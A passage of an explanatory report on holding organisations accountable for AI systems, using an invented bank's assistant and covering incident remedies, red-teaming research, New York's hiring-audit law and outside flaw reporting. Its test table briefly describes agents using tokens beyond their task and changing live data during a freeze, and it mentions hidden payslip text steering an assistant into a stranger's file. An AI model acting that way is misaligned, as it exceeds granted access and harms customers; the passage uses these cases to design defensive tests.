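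Since August 2026 the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, so a caseworker worried about the assistant would be more clearly protected if they reported a breach of data protection law, which the directive has covered from the start. California's SB 53 protects certain staff at developers of the most advanced models, so it would not protect a bank's caseworkers.

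### What the bank owes the people it harmed

Under the GDPR, the bank must tell the 11 people in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what it has done about them and whom they can contact. Writing only "We experienced a data issue" would not be enough. The woman whose former husband found her needs to know that he has her address so she can decide whether to stay there.

She can also claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss. The bank could offer to pay for new locks or a move without waiting for a claim, since it is hard for people in danger and in debt to sue.

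Wrong decisions need a different remedy. In the bank's earlier audit, staff found that the assistant had refused 154 customers over 70 who qualified for lower payments. The bank should reverse all 154 decisions, refund any charges that followed and correct any missed payments it reported to credit agencies. Compensating only those who complained would favour the most confident customers and probably leave the most distressed with nothing.

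The EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain important decisions. Like Article 73, this right will matter in practice from December 2027.

### Turning an incident into a test

Once the assistant is running again, the bank should use the incident to improve its tests, its data and its triggers. The published incidents are useful here too, since the bank can learn from them without suffering the harm:

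| Incident | Regression test | Data check | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's leaked addresses | Letters from separated couples with joint loans, where one leak is a failure | Look for other files that hold two people's details | An outgoing reply contains an address that isn't the writer's |
| PocketOS | Leave a powerful token in an unrelated file of the test copy and see whether the agent uses it | List every token, what it can do and where staff keep it | The agent uses a token that its task doesn't require |
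| Replit | Declare a freeze, then give the agent a task that tempts it to make a change | Confirm that test and live databases are separate | Any attempt to change live data during a freeze |
| Air Canada | Ask about each policy and compare the reply with the current text | Look for documents that contradict each other | An employee concedes that the assistant misled a customer |

The new trigger for addresses should hold the reply as well as raise an alarm, because an alarm alone would come after the letter had been sent. It will also stop harmless replies, such as one giving the address of a debt charity. If it holds 20 letters a day and each takes two minutes to check, staff will spend 40 minutes a day on checks. They can reduce this by adding the bank's branches and well-known charities to an approved list.

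The bank also has to examine why its earlier tests missed the fault. Its red team had given every invented customer a separate loan, so no test letter could have exposed a joint borrower's address. The testers should invent customers who are separated couples, guarantors, carers and adult children managing a parent's account, then run the privacy tests again. Adding a test only for separated couples would leave the same gap for the other groups.

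## Whether these practices hold organisations to account

Red teaming and data audits produce findings, but an organisation is accountable in Bovens's sense only if somebody has to answer for those findings. At the invented bank, somebody acts whenever a tester or an auditor reports a fault, but real testers are sometimes told to stop looking after they report one.

### What red teamers say about their employers

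For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who carry out, manage or study red teaming of generative AI. The products the interviewees tested included a therapy chatbot, a school tutoring system and a tool that writes comments on social media.

Eleven of them described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before its public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework, which gives those who would pay for it a reason to resist. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later.

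Another tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system, paused its sensors and produced fake disaster warnings. Leaders at first thought the warnings might attract attention on social media. Once they understood that the flaw was in the system's basic design and that the defenders couldn't fix it, they ordered the team to stop attacking. The bank could guard against this by letting only the risk function end an exercise early and requiring it to send the risk committee a written reason.

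Ren, Cheon and Li call this behaviour organisational resistance. They use "inertia" for exercises that find little because of how the organisation sets them up. Testers who work closely with developers, for example, tend to look for faults where the developers expect them. One manager told testers not to bother with attacks already described online, because the engineers "would have fixed it already". The only way to know is to try the attacks, so the bank reruns old ones as regression tests.

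The researchers' third term, "mediocracy", describes companies that do just enough to avoid punishment. Some testers worked from lists of banned words. On one government project, they wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand listed terms. A chatbot could pass that test and still give a suicidal user terrible advice. An engineer at a shopping company said the company wouldn't be the worst in the industry on safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

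Few testers had much contact with users. When the researchers asked whom they were protecting, testers named only vague groups, such as teenagers or the customers of an online shop. Consulting experts didn't always make up for this lack of contact. Psychologists advised the developers of the therapy chatbot, but questionnaires that work in a clinic confused or annoyed people when the chatbot sent them. At the bank, debt advisers might similarly approve questions about income that a frightened customer would stop answering halfway through.

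Eleven of the testers had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Automation did better in the puzzle-like challenges, but these testers often had to judge whether content was harmful. Tools such as Microsoft's ASSERT have appeared since. One tester used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many variants, and that red team later took over leading exercises from the defenders.

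Many red teamers had little standing in their organisations. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, who they thought were less likely to quit. An intern who finds a serious fault is poorly placed to ask a senior manager to postpone a launch. The bank's testers therefore need somebody senior in the risk function to present their findings.

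These interviews show how findings can be weakened, but not how often it happens. The participants were 26 years old on average, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Five were university researchers. The research team recruited people online and through other participants, so some may have known each other. The team also heard mostly from testers, and the boss who wanted the defenders to win might have given a different account.

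Some of the results may be specific to China, where government agencies help to compile the lists of banned words. But late testing is a problem elsewhere too. Microsoft, an American company, traces its most expensive safety failures to early design decisions that nobody questioned. *Organization Matters* cites a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, in which people who promote AI ethics inside organisations struggled with launch deadlines, demands to express ethics in numbers, and reorganisations that broke up useful working relationships. Raising a concern could also be a personal risk.

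### What practitioners believe and what their organisations do

Data audits face a similar problem, because organisations don't always carry them out even when their staff believe in them. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed 61 people who develop, manage or govern AI systems. Of these, 87% agreed that diverse data reduces bias, but only 41% said that their organisations audit datasets for bias.

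The second figure, 41%, is the share of respondents who reported that their organisations use regular audits. One passage of the paper describes it as the share who believe that regular audits can ensure diversity and inclusion, but the questionnaire asked which methods their organisations use. The other 59% don't necessarily doubt the value of audits.

The most common method, which 62% reported, was to anonymise data. This protects privacy, but it can also remove the ages or ethnicities that would show an auditor who is missing. 59% said that their organisations consider diversity and inclusion during planning and development, but only 41% said they do so once a system is in use. Only 21% reported regular audits of the systems themselves, and 30% didn't know how their organisation checks whether a system is inclusive.

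The sample is too small and lopsided to represent the industry. Malik and colleagues' 61 respondents volunteered between October and December 2024; 70% identified as Asian, 67% were men, and about half had one to five years' experience. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% would run from about 30% to 54%. Junior staff may also be unaware of audits that another department carries out. Still, developers who have never heard of an audit are unlikely to be fixing the problems it found.

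### New York City's law on hiring tools

One response is to make audits compulsory. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, under Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion. Employers that use an automated tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, and they face fines if they don't.

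For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each one has considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers its tool. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in a decision. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving that role to human managers. Some managers make their own decisions, while others may approve nearly everything the software recommends. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which kind of manager the employer has.

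The law also gives employers a reason to decide that it doesn't cover them. Suppose an employer privately calculates an impact ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants. Publishing the figure would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If the employer decides that its managers have the predominant role in hiring decisions, it publishes nothing, and somebody would have to investigate to prove otherwise. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Fisher Phillips describes proposed state laws that would close this loophole and let applicants sue employers and the suppliers of their hiring tools.

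The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. The breaches were not proven, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

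A regulator that waits for complaints will miss most problems with hiring software. Applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them, and those who never received a notice may not know that the employer used software.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The law firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The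 department can now check more employers, but its larger budget isn't evidence that more of them publish audits or that their tools have become fairer.

New York's experience is evidence against relying on a legal duty alone, but the comptroller's audit did hold the department to account. The comptroller had the power to examine the department, published the findings, and got a public commitment to change. The employers' audits lacked most of these features. The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless somebody challenges it under another law.

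### The charge that audits serve as cover

Critics argue that testing can protect an organisation from accountability. In the title of a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming for generative AI is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a display that reassures people without making them safer. They argued that red teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards, and that organisations should define what an exercise is for, which realistic threats it covers, and what will happen to the results.

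Birhane and colleagues call AI auditing a "broken bus". As Rezk and colleagues summarise the argument, people in the field prefer narrow technical evaluation to the judgement and institutions that would give an audit consequences. For example, an auditor might calculate the bank's impact ratio precisely even though nobody is responsible for deciding whether 0.70 is acceptable.

Research on organisations suggests how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *Organization Matters* draws on a 2012 review by Bromley and Powell, who describe two ways an organisation's formal commitments can fail to produce the intended results. In the first, the organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. The bank might require a red-team exercise for every new version, then exempt each one as a minor update. In the second, staff follow the policy, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The bank's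 testers might send the same 200 letters every quarter, long after developers have tuned the assistant to pass them.

An inspector can catch the first problem by comparing the list of releases with the list of exercises. The second is harder to detect because the paperwork is complete. It can also do more damage than having no tests, since a director who sees a clean report every quarter may stop asking questions.

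Defenders of these practices can point to Amsterdam, which ended its welfare model after its own pilot showed bias and poor results. The city had published details and let journalists examine the system, which would have made bad results hard to ignore. Testing also creates a record. If the bank's red team reports a leak and the head of hardship lending does nothing, a regulator can later prove that the head knew about it, whereas without the test the head could plausibly claim ignorance.

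That record helps only if somebody can obtain it and has a reason to look. The critics are therefore right that an organisation can test extensively and still answer to nobody. But most of their examples are of weak tests or a lack of consequences, which are reasons to improve the practices. Ren, Cheon and Li, whose interviews supply some of the most discouraging evidence, still want companies to red team throughout development.

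### Independent auditors and publication

Independent auditors are the obvious remedy, but they can't easily stay independent when the organisation they examine chooses and pays them. Rezk and colleagues note that auditors have discretion wherever the rules are ambiguous. Companies can then pick the auditor whose benchmarks suit them, which pushes the whole market towards minimal compliance.

Suppose the bank asks three firms how they would audit its assistant for equal treatment. One would compare approval rates, another would also review wrongful refusals, and the third would interview refused customers. The head of hardship lending has an incentive to choose the first, which is likely to be the cheapest and the least embarrassing. The bank could reduce this problem by having the board's audit committee set the criteria, choose the firm and approve any decision to replace it. A regulator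 could go further and assign auditors itself.

Publication lets outsiders check an organisation's work only if they can find and use what it publishes. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of New York's law, conducted with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. The study concluded that the law was failing applicants, who were unlikely to be able to find or use the documents. Someone applying to 30 companies would have to search 30 websites for documents that might not exist, then work out what an impact ratio of 0.78 means for their application.

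A public register would help, because journalists and regulators could compare employers in one place and see which were missing. It should also list employers that decided the law doesn't cover their tools, with their reasons. The bank's full red-team reports could serve as a manual for attackers, so it would be better to send them to the regulator and publish only the number of findings, their severity and how many remain open.

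### Letting outsiders report flaws

Independent auditors usually look at a system for a few weeks, while customers and researchers may come across flaws at any time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) reports that people who find a flaw often either email the developer and never hear what became of it, or post it on social media, which embarrasses the company but doesn't ensure a repair.

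Longpre, Appel and colleagues, from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a dozen other institutions, proposed three changes in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

1. A standard report form, so that a company can reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. People who use it would agree to rules such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
2. Protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Many AI companies' terms restrict such testing, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks a lawsuit or a banned account.
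3. A disclosure coordination centre, which would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

The third change matters because flaws can transfer between systems with similar data or designs. If a customer discovers that hidden text in a payslip can make a bank's assistant open a stranger's file, other banks that use the same model may have the same weakness. A coordination centre would warn those banks, which the first bank has little reason to do because they are its competitors.

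The proposal borrows from software security, where companies once resisted bug reports and many now pay for them. That precedent is encouraging, but security bugs are usually easier to confirm than unfair treatment. A developer can run an attack and see the leaked file, whereas a customer who suspects that the assistant gives older people worse plans has only the decision in their own case as evidence, while the bank holds the other 4,999 decisions from that week.

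Some projects try to help people without technical training produce stronger evidence. Rezk and colleagues describe WeAudit, which guides users through documenting harms from image generators and turns their accounts into reports for developers. They also describe PHAWM, which gives people without AI expertise tools and methods to audit predictive and generative systems.

A deployer can adopt the first two changes without waiting for the industry. The bank could publish a short form and promise that it won't sue anyone who follows its rules or close their account. It should limit this promise to tests on the person's own account. It can't give permission on behalf of the provider, whose terms may forbid the test. The staff who already sort reports for the escalation path could also handle reports sent through the form.

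An organisation has less control over what outsiders report. A manager can tell a red team to ease off, as the manager in China did, but can't tell every customer to. However, outside reporting depends on outsiders noticing the problem, so it won't reveal a wrongful refusal that looks like an ordinary one.

### Telling a working programme from a formal one

Board members and regulators can't repeat every test, so they depend on reports from the people they oversee. Suppose two banks each recorded 40 findings last year, ten of them critical, and released 30 new versions of their AI systems:

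| Measure | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Findings past their deadline | 6 | 0 |
| Average time from a confirmed critical finding to a decision | 3 days | 2 days |
| Releases delayed or stopped | 4 | 0 |
| Repairs that passed their first retest | 26 of 33 | 33 of 33 |

The second bank looks better on every line, but a board member who asks how it arrived at the figures might conclude that it is worse.

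The second bank has no overdue findings because managers moved 14 deadlines. A board should count lateness from the original date and list every extension with the name of the person who approved it. It should also be wary of reports that give figures on activity instead of figures on repairs. City & State (2026) reported in August that a follow-up audit of New York City agencies' use of AI found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. A city spokesperson responded that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, which is useful but doesn't show that the city has carried out the earlier recommendations.

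The two-day average covers only the seven critical findings on which somebody made a decision. Those decisions took 14 days in total. The other three have been waiting for 30, 45 and 60 days. Counting the time they have waited so far, the average for all ten is at least 14.9 days:

> (14 + 30 + 45 + 60) ÷ 10 = 14.9

The board should ask for the longest wait as well as the average, both measured from when a second tester confirms the fault. If the wait is measured from when a manager accepts the finding, the manager can shorten the recorded wait by leaving the report unopened.

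A year in which all 30 releases pass could mean that the developers are very good, but if tests ought to block one release in ten, the chance of that happening is only about 4%. A bank that tests early may never need to block a release at the end, so the board can ask what the developers changed before each release because of a test. It should also ask how much any delays mattered commercially. Missing an advertised launch date shows that a finding can outweigh a commercial interest, while postponing a minor update that nobody was waiting for is weak evidence of this. If nobody has ever used their authority to stop a release, even in a drill, the board doesn't know whether it works.

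The board should also question perfect retest results, given how few serious AI flaws Cobalt's customers had fixed. At the second bank, the developers retested their own repairs using only the original attack. At the first bank, other people tried variations of it, and seven of the 33 repairs failed. This is good for customers, because the bank found the failures before an attacker did. The board should check that each failed repair went back to its owner with a new deadline, and that repaired faults don't keep returning in later versions.

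If the board rewards managers for good figures, managers may record fewer findings or rate them as less serious. Internal audit can check for this by picking a few failed tests from the raw logs and tracing each one to a decision. Starting from the official list of findings would miss anything that someone had kept off it. Auditors and regulators should also talk to testers without their managers present and ask whether anyone has told them to avoid a subject, soften a report or let the defenders win.

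Internal audit can test the whole route from the red team to the risk committee by planting faults. With the chief risk officer's agreement, it could put an outdated fee policy and a file-lookup tool with excessive access into the test copy, and tell nobody else. It could then check whether the red team finds the faults, what grades they receive, and whether they reach the risk committee on time. If the testers report the faulty tool on day 9 but the committee never hears of it, the auditors can trace the report to the last person who had it.
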